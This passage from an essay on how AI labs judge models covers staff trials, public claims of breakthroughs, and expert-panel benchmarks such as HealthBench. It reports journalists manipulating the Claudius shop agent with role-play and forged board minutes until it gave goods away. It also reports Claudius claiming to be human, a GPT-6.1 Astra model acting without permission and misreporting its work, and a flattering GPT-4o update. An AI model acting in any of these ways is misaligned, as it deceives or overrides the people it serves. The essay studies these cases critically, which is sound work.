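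Anthropic staff talked Claudius, an AI shopkeeper, into selling products at a loss, especially tungsten cubes. At one point Claudius also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop because Claudius made too many mistakes.

The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a better-run business. Claudius now ran on newer models and had tools for checking costs and suppliers, and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The business had expanded to New York and London and now had few weeks in which it lost money.

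Some of the improvement came from the software. Anthropic made Claudius research a product before quoting a price or delivery time, which led to higher prices and more realistic dates. The manager was less helpful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but refunds tripled, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it.

Some of the improvement came from changes in the customers' behaviour, though. Anthropic noted that its staff had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals. If they went from trying ten tricks a week to two, for example, the shop would lose less money even if Claudius were just as easy to fool. Anthropic noticed this slowdown in its internal red teaming and asked The Wall Street Journal to let its journalists try both versions.

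The test began in mid-November 2025 and lasted three weeks. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that carried the Journal's account, describes the results.

| Trial | Model | Customers | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's office, first phase | Sonnet 3.7 | Staff in San Francisco | The shop lost money |
| Anthropic's offices, second phase | Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5, with an AI manager for part of the phase | Staff in three cities | Loss-making weeks largely disappeared |
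| Newsroom, first version | Sonnet 3.7 | A few journalists, then nearly 70 | The shop went more than $1,000 into the red |
| Newsroom, second version | Sonnet 4.5 with an AI manager | The same newsroom | It held firm for a while, then made everything free |

The first version followed its rules strictly while only a handful of journalists had access, but it became easier to talk out of them after nearly 70 people joined. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all. Another accused it of breaking an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. A few people doing a spot check, or someone having a 20-message conversation, could easily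 have formed a good impression of the same system.

The second version turned down requests for lower prices until a reporter presented forged documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the manager's powers. Claudius and Seymour Cash accepted them.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and the journalists weren't typical customers, because they were trying to break the system. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because the long conversations had filled the model's working memory. Anthropic also said that this version of the model had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use. Still, the trial showed that the better results in Anthropic's offices didn't carry over to determined strangers. Anthropic saw the newsroom's results as a list of things to fix, and in its December post it described the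 system as still vulnerable.

One episode in Anthropic's office involved specialised knowledge. A product engineer asked Claudius about agreeing in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Neither Claudius nor the other AI agent, Seymour Cash, saw a problem, and Seymour Cash called the idea "brilliant". Then another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

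Someone caught the error because colleagues could read the conversation. Suppose one person in 200 knows about this law. A lone tester would have a 0.5% chance of knowing about it, but if 100 people follow the conversation, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 39%. So a lab can catch more specialised errors by letting many employees read the same answers. This works less well when spotting the error requires clinical experience that hardly anyone on the staff has.

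### Which cases become public

These cases became public partly because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often staff judgments are right. Customers usually never hear about a serious fault that testers find and the lab fixes before launch, so looking only at published failures could make dogfooding seem less useful than it is. But nobody has much reason to write about an update that testers disliked and that turned out to be fine. A case such as GPT-4o, where testers gave a warning and management ignored it, is more likely to be reported, which could make testers seem more reliable than they are.

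OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare public example of a lab stopping a release. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the decision. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. The model had become less lazy, but it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. The published explanation is therefore based on test results, and it doesn't show whether the spot checks that OpenAI had promised to take more seriously contributed to the decision.

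The sources also have their own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about their failures when they needed to win back users' trust. Several of the people who spoke about Bard had worked on AI ethics and felt that Google had ignored them. Each source decided what to include, though this doesn't make the accounts false.

Customers can only complain about faults they notice, which is the most serious gap for specialised fields. They could see that ChatGPT was flattering them and that Claude Code had forgotten what it was doing. If an update had instead made a model slightly worse at judging drug interactions, both staff and customers might have liked it, and the company would have had no backlash to explain.

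Before each release, a lab could record every tester's verdict, including those of testers who saw no problem, and compare these a few months later with what had happened. It would then know how often its testers caught real faults and how often they raised false alarms. For medical or legal answers, it would have to pay experts to check a random sample, because customer complaints would reveal only some of the errors.

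## Public claims that staff based on their own trials

Employees of AI labs also announce their impressions in public, where specialists can check them. They have done this in mathematics, radiology and literary fiction, and some of their claims have held up much better than others.

### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of hard problems, many still unsolved three decades after his death. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, tracks them on a website. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how a claim about these problems grew in October 2025. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, posted that GPT-5 had dealt with ten of the problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on another eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According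 to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers echoed this.

Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found references to existing work that solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" means only that he personally doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Nobody disputed that the solutions were correct. Sellke's wording was compatible with what GPT-5 had done, but Weil's wasn't, because a problem can be listed as open long after someone has solved it. Someone can follow every line of a proof without knowing that it appeared in a journal decades ago. A message to Bloom, who kept the list, before the announcement would probably have prevented the mistake. The search was useful, since GPT-5 had found solutions that Bloom had missed.

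OpenAI was more careful in February 2026, when it published its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by leading experts. For some problems, it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment, and it acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, the company considered at least five of the proofs likely to be correct. It also accepted that another proof, in which it had been confident, was wrong. So staff with considerable mathematical knowledge could still approve a faulty proof outside their own specialty.

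The models then improved, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and this problem really was open. Weil's report about GPT-5 was still false, but anyone who took the October 2025 embarrassment as proof that AI couldn't solve open problems was wrong within months.

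A year after Weil's post, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider normal for mathematics at this level. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the papers by then.

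OpenAI also disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It produced at least partial results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI regarded 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. Outsiders can learn very little from a list of successes without the number of attempts. Here, the two together show that the model fails at most hard problems but still solves hundreds.

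### What a proof checker settles

Around 45% of the 722 papers came with code in Lean, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Mathematicians write theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language, and a small trusted core of the software checks that each step follows from the ones before. Other people can also export a proof and check it independently (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes the problem that Lean addresses as a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result.

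An employee with no training in number theory can therefore run the code and learn that the formal statement follows from the axioms of mathematics. (Lean has had a bug in that trusted core, so even this isn't beyond all doubt, but it is far better evidence than an impression.)

The employee may still be mistaken about what the formal statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by and for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

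aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks like Fermat's theorem, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would notice that slip quickly, since Lean would reject every attempt to prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is harder to catch. Suppose someone excluded 0 but wrote "n is a multiple of 4" where the theorem has "n is at least 3". Lean would accept a valid proof of that statement, but it would cover only a case for which Fermat himself found the argument in the seventeenth century. A reader who saw only the file name and Lean's approval would think that the machine had proved the whole theorem.

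A milder problem arose in October. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI never said that the code covered more than this. But an employee could easily turn "the paper comes with Lean code" into "the computer has checked the conjecture", much as "listed as open" became "unsolved".

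The two statements are much harder to compare in some cases than in others. Another paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library, so there is little room for misunderstanding. By contrast, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's meaning depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. In November, the Xena post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

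Running the check can take a lot of work. Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

In December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the formal part again covers less than the papers. The conjecture says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but checking that claim still requires people who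 can follow the papers.

Lean also cannot show whether a result is new, which was the question Weil got wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, produced by an early version of its Astra model with about $2,000 of computing. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) describes two mathematicians who recognised their own arguments, uncited, in the machine-checked proofs. *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett) also reports objections from mathematicians to the company's approach. The complaint can be justified even if the proofs are entirely correct. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that it drew on advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study for the October release, and promises better citations in future.

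Specialists no longer doubt that AI can prove theorems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems". They have worked on formal mathematics for years, and they worry that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage if people do it badly.

### Scans sent to Grok

No tool can check interpretations of medical images the way Lean checks proofs. On 29 October 2024 Elon Musk, who owns X and founded the AI company xAI, invited people to submit X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to xAI's chatbot Grok. Musk wrote that Grok was at an early stage but "already quite accurate". By the next day the post had 39.3 million views, according to AuntMinnie's *Elon Musk invites submission of medical images to xAI's Grok*. *Elon Musk asked people to upload their medical data to X* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes the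 invitation as a way for Grok to learn to interpret scans.

Musk asked people to report where Grok was right and where it needed work, which in effect extended a staff trial to the public. Most people can't read a scan, but several radiologists took part. *Radiologists test Elon Musk's image AI tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that some were disappointed. Thibaut Jacques, a French radiologist, submitted an MRI scan of a frozen shoulder, an easy case with a typical pattern, and found Grok's analysis "too generic".

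Jacques knew the diagnosis before asking, so he could tell at once that the answer was inadequate. His report is good evidence that Grok couldn't be relied on for that sort of image in 2024. It doesn't show how often Grok was wrong, because the radiologists chose the images and a disappointing answer makes a more interesting post than a competent one. It is also weak evidence about Grok in 2026, which is a much later system.

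In January 2026 Musk repeated the invitation by reposting a video of himself, first uploaded the previous June, with the words "Try it!" (Fortune, 2026). According to LatestLY, he says in the video that Grok's diagnosis from an X-ray or MRI scan is, "from what I've seen", at least as good as a doctor's and sometimes better. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges Everyone to 'Try' Grok* quotes him as saying that he had "not seen it be wrong yet".

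That remark describes a run without errors but omits the number of scans and the detection rate. Musk isn't a radiologist. To know that Grok did better than a doctor in a particular case, someone needs a reference answer, such as what a surgeon later found. Without one, Musk could only have seen that Grok and the doctor disagreed.

People who believe Grok helped them also have a much better story to post than people who got an ordinary or mistaken answer. If one in every 10,000 views of the 2024 post led someone to upload a scan, there would be about 3,900 scans. If Grok misread half of them, and one in 50 of the people with a correct reading posted about it, Musk could still have seen about 40 sincere success stories. These numbers are invented, and Grok may be far more accurate than that, but the stories would look much the same either way.

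OpenAI supported its health claims differently when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman called it "by far our most reliable model for health" and said that it scored higher than its predecessor on a test OpenAI had made with 250 physicians, according to HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today*. Physicians outside the company can question whether such a test resembles what patients ask or whether its standards are too lenient, but they can't question "from what I've seen" in the same way. Still, a company's most reliable model can give dangerous advice fairly often. HealthExec said that acting on the model's advice without first consulting a good physician would still be unwise.

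### A story about grief

On 11 March 2025 Altman posted a short story by an unreleased OpenAI model that he described as "good at creative writing". He wrote that this was the first time he had been really struck by something an AI had written. thezvi's *They Took MY Job?* reproduces the story and its prompt, which asked for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own artifice, and the narrator opens by admitting that the story "comes with instructions".

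Sherrer (2025), in *Should AI Write Fiction?*, found that famous authors had vastly different opinions, and one called the story "pastiche garbage". *MFA vs. LLM*, in the fiction newsletter Counter Craft, describes more boredom than outrage. Its author started the story, found it uninteresting and moved on, and looked at it more closely only after a reader's email and some interesting essays by other people.

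Altman had claimed that the story struck him, which no critic can refute, and that the model was good at creative writing. The public evidence for the second claim was a single story that he had chosen, and he didn't say how many others he had read first. If a model wrote a striking story only once in 50 attempts on average, someone who read 50 would have a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98^50). Outsiders couldn't try other prompts, because OpenAI hadn't released the model and Altman wasn't sure when or how it would.

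The prompt may also have happened to suit the model. When an AI narrates a story about its own artificiality, readers can excuse faults that would ruin a story about two brothers selling a farm. If the narrator's grief seems secondhand, they may assume that is intentional. A fairer trial would have included several kinds of story, with the worst ones published alongside the best.

Altman reacted much like the lay readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, who also liked AI passages that trained writers rejected. The trained writers changed their minds after fine-tuning, which gives his broader claim some support, though the model wasn't the one Altman had praised.

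### What people remember afterwards

A correction or a careful test often arrives later than the claim and is usually duller. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) reports controlled online experiments, using imaginary products, on how this might affect people's beliefs. According to a description carried by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the researchers told participants that a product had received a number of reviews and asked them to guess whether a randomly selected one was positive. Before guessing, participants saw a statistic about the reviews, a story about a single review, or nothing. The researchers compared the immediate effect on their guesses with the effect after a delay.

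At first the statistics changed people's beliefs more than the stories did, which was appropriate because a statistic summarises many reviews. After a day, the effect of the statistics had shrunk by about 73% and the effect of the stories by 32%. So if a statistic initially raised someone's estimate by 20 percentage points and a story raised it by 12, a day later the statistic's effect would be about 5 points and the story's about 8. In general, a story will have the larger effect by the next day if its initial effect was at least 40% of the statistic's (0.27 / 0.68).

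Corrections also seem to work less well on stories. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) gave people false information in online experiments that paid them for accuracy. False numbers had little or no effect on people's beliefs, while false stories had a substantial effect that remained even though people had reason to disregard them. ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), a summary from the research group behind the study, adds that the effect is particularly strong when the misinformation is part of an emotional narrative.

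Neither study was about AI, and people have more at stake when deciding whether to trust a chatbot with an MRI scan than when guessing about a product that doesn't exist. If the results carry over, though, people will remember a story about a chatbot spotting something a doctor missed for longer than they remember the chatbot's error rate, and the story will still influence some of them after a radiologist has shown that the chatbot was wrong. Lab employees presumably remember things the same way. At a launch meeting, they may still remember a colleague's vivid success with the new model from a week earlier but have forgotten most of the evaluation scores.

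## Panels of domain experts

Evaluation scores in specialised fields often come from an expert panel. A lab whose staff know no medicine or law can still test a model on both, because the experts put their knowledge into the questions and the marking. The final score may not reflect all of that knowledge.

### From recruitment to a score

In *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) describe building such a test for investment banking, management consulting, law and primary medical care. They interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the best to spend an hour or two writing sample questions and rubrics. The 76 experts who contributed had an average of 7.25 years of experience. These experts listed the most common tasks in their own jobs and wrote prompts based on them, with documents such as patient records attached. Reviewers from the same pool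 of experts checked each prompt, and the test included 200 of the 300 prompts that contributors had started.

Each expert then wrote a rubric. In one law example, a musician's heir asks about an estate that includes three albums. A contract calls the albums "works made for hire", which would mean the musician never owned the copyright. One criterion requires the answer to conclude that the contract is wrong, because US law lists nine categories of work that can qualify this way and sound recordings aren't among them. A lay judge who had read the contract might well accept the opposite conclusion, but once a lawyer has written the criterion, anyone can check whether an answer meets it.

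A model can also check answers against the criteria, much more cheaply than an expert can. Fennelly and colleagues had three models mark every criterion as pass or fail and settled disagreements by majority vote. An answer's score was the share of criteria it passed. When experts marked one model's answers against all 5,818 criteria, the panel of models agreed with them 89% of the time, from 84% in law to 95% in consulting.

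The researchers also gave each model every task three times. A model's best and worst scores on the same task differed by 11.9 percentage points on average, so a tester who asks once may get an unusually good or bad answer.

### HealthBench and the doctors who disagree

OpenAI's HealthBench is a much larger test of the same kind. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, counts 48,562 rubric criteria, or almost ten per conversation.

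An answer's score is its points minus any deductions, divided by the most points it could have earned. If a rubric offers 20 points, and an answer earns 14 but loses 6 for bad advice, it scores 8 out of 20, or 40%. OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 to mark the answers.

OpenAI also asked physicians to mark some of the answers, to check whether GPT-4.1 marked like a doctor. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model, so the model was about as good a stand-in for a physician as another physician was. But because physicians often disagreed, a single physician's verdict may be weak evidence of an answer's quality.

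Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes of this disagreement. They analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians had judged the same case, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

That leaves raw agreement of about 78%, which flatters the panel. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Corrected for chance, the agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.38. (OpenAI's range of 55% to 75% is lower than the raw figure, probably because it came from a measure that gives the less common "not met" verdicts equal weight.)

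Removing a lab's harshest and most lenient markers would hardly reduce this disagreement, because differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case and how a particular physician judged it. Medical specialty explained very little of the disagreement.

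Missing information was one cause of disagreement that a lab could address. When a conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high. If they disagreed on 20% of clear cases, for example, they would disagree on about 39% of unclear ones. Genuine uncertainty in medicine had no such effect. Perhaps doctors can agree that an answer should admit that nobody knows, but not on how much to tell a patient who hasn't mentioned their age or other medicines. Supplying the missing information would reduce disagreement only a little, though, because its absence explained about 3% of the variation.

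The average over thousands of cases is more reliable than any single verdict because one-off differences of opinion tend to cancel out. But adding more physicians won't remove an error that most of them share.

HealthBench has also become less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that independently re-runs medical benchmarks, ran it on eight models of very different ability in the autumn of 2026. The models' scores were so close that the project left HealthBench out of its index.

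### The same product on hard and everyday questions

In April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians along with HealthBench Professional, a harder test of 525 conversations about clinicians' own work. About a third came from red teaming by doctors, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural frequency, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The product scored 59.0, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4, the model it ran on. Physicians answering questions in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7.

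OpenAI also ran a very different trial before the launch. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* reports that the company's physician advisers tried 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. This was in effect dogfooding by domain experts who were also the product's intended users.

Scores of 59 and 99.6 can both be accurate for the same product, partly because they measure different things. The advisers judged whether a response was safe and accurate, while under the rubrics a response earned points for everything a good response should contain. An answer that names the right drug and dose but omits a follow-up blood test might pass the advisers' review and get half marks on the rubric.

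The choice of questions also affects the score. Suppose 10% of clinicians' everyday questions are hard, and a product scores 50 on those and 90 on the rest, for an average of 86. If a test includes hard questions at 3.5 times their usual frequency, they make up 35% of it, and the same product averages 76. Choosing some questions because models failed on them lowers the score further. OpenAI reported a similar spread for GPT-5 on the original HealthBench. The version that reasons before answering scored 67.2 on the whole test, 46.2 on a subset of hard conversations and 95.7 on a set of criteria that at least two physicians had validated.

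A hospital needs the everyday sample to estimate how often its doctors will get a bad answer. Nearly every answer in that sample passes, so a lab needs the hard sample to find what to fix or to tell which of two good models is better.

Rubrics give no credit for knowledge that a doctor leaves out of an answer, so the physicians' 43.7 doesn't mean that doctors are wrong more than half the time. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had other physicians write answers to 285 cases from a Chinese medical benchmark, and on average the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria in each rubric. Doctors tend to leave things out of written replies, perhaps because the points seem obvious or because time is short. The 15-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians therefore shows that it covered more of what the panel wanted to read. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model makes better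 decisions about patients.

OpenAI adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length to keep models from winning simply by writing more. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark deducts about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The report's own model averaged about 4,400 characters per answer, which lowered its score by around 7 points.

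### What the advisers' verdict is worth

The advisers' trial avoided two of the biggest weaknesses of an ordinary staff trial, because the questions came from clinicians' real work and the people judging the answers had medical training. It covered 6,924 conversations, far more than any spot check. If each conversation was counted once, the advisers objected to about 28 of them.

OpenAI hasn't published the doctors' detection rate, so the number of errors they missed is unknown. A busy doctor may, for example, look up an unfamiliar dose but trust one that sounds familiar. If the doctors noticed half of the unsafe or inaccurate responses, the true rate would be 0.8% instead of 0.4%. That would still be a good result, and a group of programmers could not have established anything like it.

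The company also chose the advisers. Doctors who agree to advise an AI company may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, and better at phrasing questions for it. They may also avoid tasks they know it does badly. None of this implies that their ratings were dishonest, and they had a professional reason to take errors seriously. But the 99.6% comes from those doctors and their questions, and a sceptical nurse in a rural clinic might get a different result.

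HealthBench Professional is easier to check, because OpenAI published the test and outsiders can run it on any model. *InclusionMed* did so in November 2026. The project divided the questions into five kinds of work, and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 in each, so its overall score must be higher than the 59.0 that ChatGPT for Clinicians achieved in April. Astra did not have the special workspace that had helped GPT-5.4.

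The breakdown also shows why a lay tester might overrate these models. The ten models ranked highest overall in the project's index all did best at communicating with patients, with a median score of 69.1, compared with 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations. Of these three skills, a lay tester can judge communication best.

### Panels in other professions

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and covered a much wider range of jobs, with 44 occupations including lawyers, accountants and nurses. Each expert needed at least four years of experience, and the average was 14 years. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

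The experts supplied tasks from their own work, along with what a professional had produced for each one. A task took a professional seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the human's and said which was better, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

This method doesn't need a rubric that lists every strength and fault in advance, so a lawyer can reject a contract for a flaw nobody thought of. But an expert's preference can mix correctness with taste, as it did for the dietitians and psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' experiment. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result, and experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at accuracy, such as following instructions and getting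 calculations right.

The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. Grok's output sometimes mentioned Grok by name, and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, so some experts may have guessed which work came from a model.

The published results are also old. GDPval's headline figures and APEX's, where GPT-5 led with 64.2%, date from 2025, so they don't show how well GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026 would do. Expert comparisons are so expensive that some later researchers using GDPval's tasks have a model judge the work instead. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, used three models as judges and checked their judgments against each other.

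The table compares how often judges agreed in these studies.

| Judges | What they decided | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval experts with one another | Which piece of work is better | 71% |
| GDPval's automated grader with experts | Which piece of work is better | 66% |
| Three model judges with one another, in *Joules-to-GDP* | Which piece of work is better | 72% to 77% |
| HealthBench physicians with one another | Whether an answer meets a criterion | About 78% |
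| APEX's three-model panel with experts | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 89% |

APEX's criteria are mostly about specific facts, such as whether a memo says that sound recordings fall outside the nine categories. The HealthBench criteria that several physicians marked were broader, and most required a judgment about quality. People agree much more easily on whether a sentence is present than on whether advice is suitably cautious, so APEX's higher figure doesn't mean that its experts or models were better.

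Disagreement between experts limits what a panel can establish, but experts can still catch errors that lay judges may miss. Two lawyers may disagree about which memo is better and still both notice a clause that the law doesn't allow. Because experts disagree, it is better to have several of them judge each answer, and to publish how often they split, than to trust a single expert's impression.

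### When the company owns the test

OpenAI wrote HealthBench Professional, recruited its physicians, supplied the model that grades it, and sells a product that scored highest on it. At least some of this probably affected the result. For example, the company's physicians may have built the same idea of a good answer into both its models and its test.

Independent results give this worry some support. In the *InclusionMed* project's tests, GPT-6 Astra outscored the other top-ten models in all six medical specialties compared on HealthBench Professional. But it came seventh of the ten on PhysicianBench, where a model must work through electronic health records. Astra completed 46% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%.

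One innocent explanation is that writing a good reply and operating a records system require different skills, and a model could easily be better at one. OpenAI also points out that its models ranked at the top of two outside evaluations, MedMarks and Stanford University's MedHELM. A lead on a company's own test should still count for less than the same lead on someone else's, but publishing the test makes it possible to compare the two.

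Outsiders can't do that with panels whose questions and answers stay inside the company. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that a panel of physicians had compared answers from other physicians with answers from several of the company's models. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, higher than the physicians' on every quality it considered. Using separate groups of physicians to write and judge answers is good practice, but readers can't check whether the questions were representative.

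OpenAI ran a similar review of mental-health answers in October 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 responses to serious situations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The spot checks of the flattering GPT-4o update six months earlier had apparently lacked this sort of clinical judgment. These reductions are relative, so they don't show how often the new model still fails, which would matter a great deal to someone in a crisis. A 50% reduction could be a fall from 40% of responses to 20%, or from 2% to 1%.

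### Errors that no criterion mentions

Even a panel with no conflict of interest can write a rubric that misses dangerous mistakes. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this with medical answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They had another model insert a single mistake into each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study, and leave the rest unchanged. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

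The researchers then marked both versions of each answer with the benchmarks' own rubrics. The two versions most often got the same score. If a tie counts as half a win, the original won only about 60% of the time on HealthBench and little more than 50% on HealthBench Professional. A rate of 50% would mean that the scores didn't distinguish the original from the damaged version. HealthBench Professional averaged 2.2 criteria per question in this study, compared with 11.5 for HealthBench, so its criteria were less likely to cover the changed fact.

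Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers strongly agreed that they mattered. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high barely changed the score. A rubric may check that the answer recommends the right drug and tells the patient to see a doctor, but the physician who wrote it had no reason to add a check for such a large overdose. If physicians write the rubric but never read the answer, the panel could therefore miss an outdated dose in confident prose, as a model designer probably would.

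A doctor reading the answer would have a good chance of noticing. OpenAI's trial with its advisers therefore has an advantage over its benchmark, despite the doubts about who took part, because the advisers could object to anything they saw, including problems no one had predicted.

Farrow and colleagues planted these errors, and models may make different ones on their own. The researchers also hadn't confirmed that the original answers were free of errors. Still, a high rubric score shows that an answer contains what the panel asked for, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer contains nothing harmful.

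Labs could add automatic fact-checking. When Farrow and colleagues had a model search for evidence on each claim, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors in answers that had scored no differently from the originals on the rubric. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong. If most were right, an expert would have to sort through many false alarms.

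### Models that mark other models

The marking can also go wrong. A good model usually agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other. In *MeditronFO* (2026), an open model called Gemma scored 0.698 for agreement with physicians' verdicts on HealthBench, compared with 0.672 for the physicians themselves, where 1 is perfect agreement. Using a model to mark answers is therefore reasonable when the alternative is a single doctor.

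Models used as graders can still differ in strictness. On part of HealthBench, Gemma scored one model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported, though differences in how the researchers ran that model may have contributed. Gumus cites another health benchmark where changing the grader moved most of the models' pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and the model it ran on. Scores from different graders therefore shouldn't go in the same ranking.

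Adding more model judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge the same material, then rewrote the parts of the rubrics where the models disagreed most. After the rewrite, the models agreed with each other more often on news summaries, but no more often with human experts. On HealthBench, the rewrite didn't clearly improve either kind of agreement. If several models all favour long, tidy answers, their agreement isn't evidence that the answers are good.

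A lab can deal with much of this by sending a random sample of answers to experts and comparing their marks with the model's. It would need to repeat the comparison when the models change.

### One good answer and a whole job

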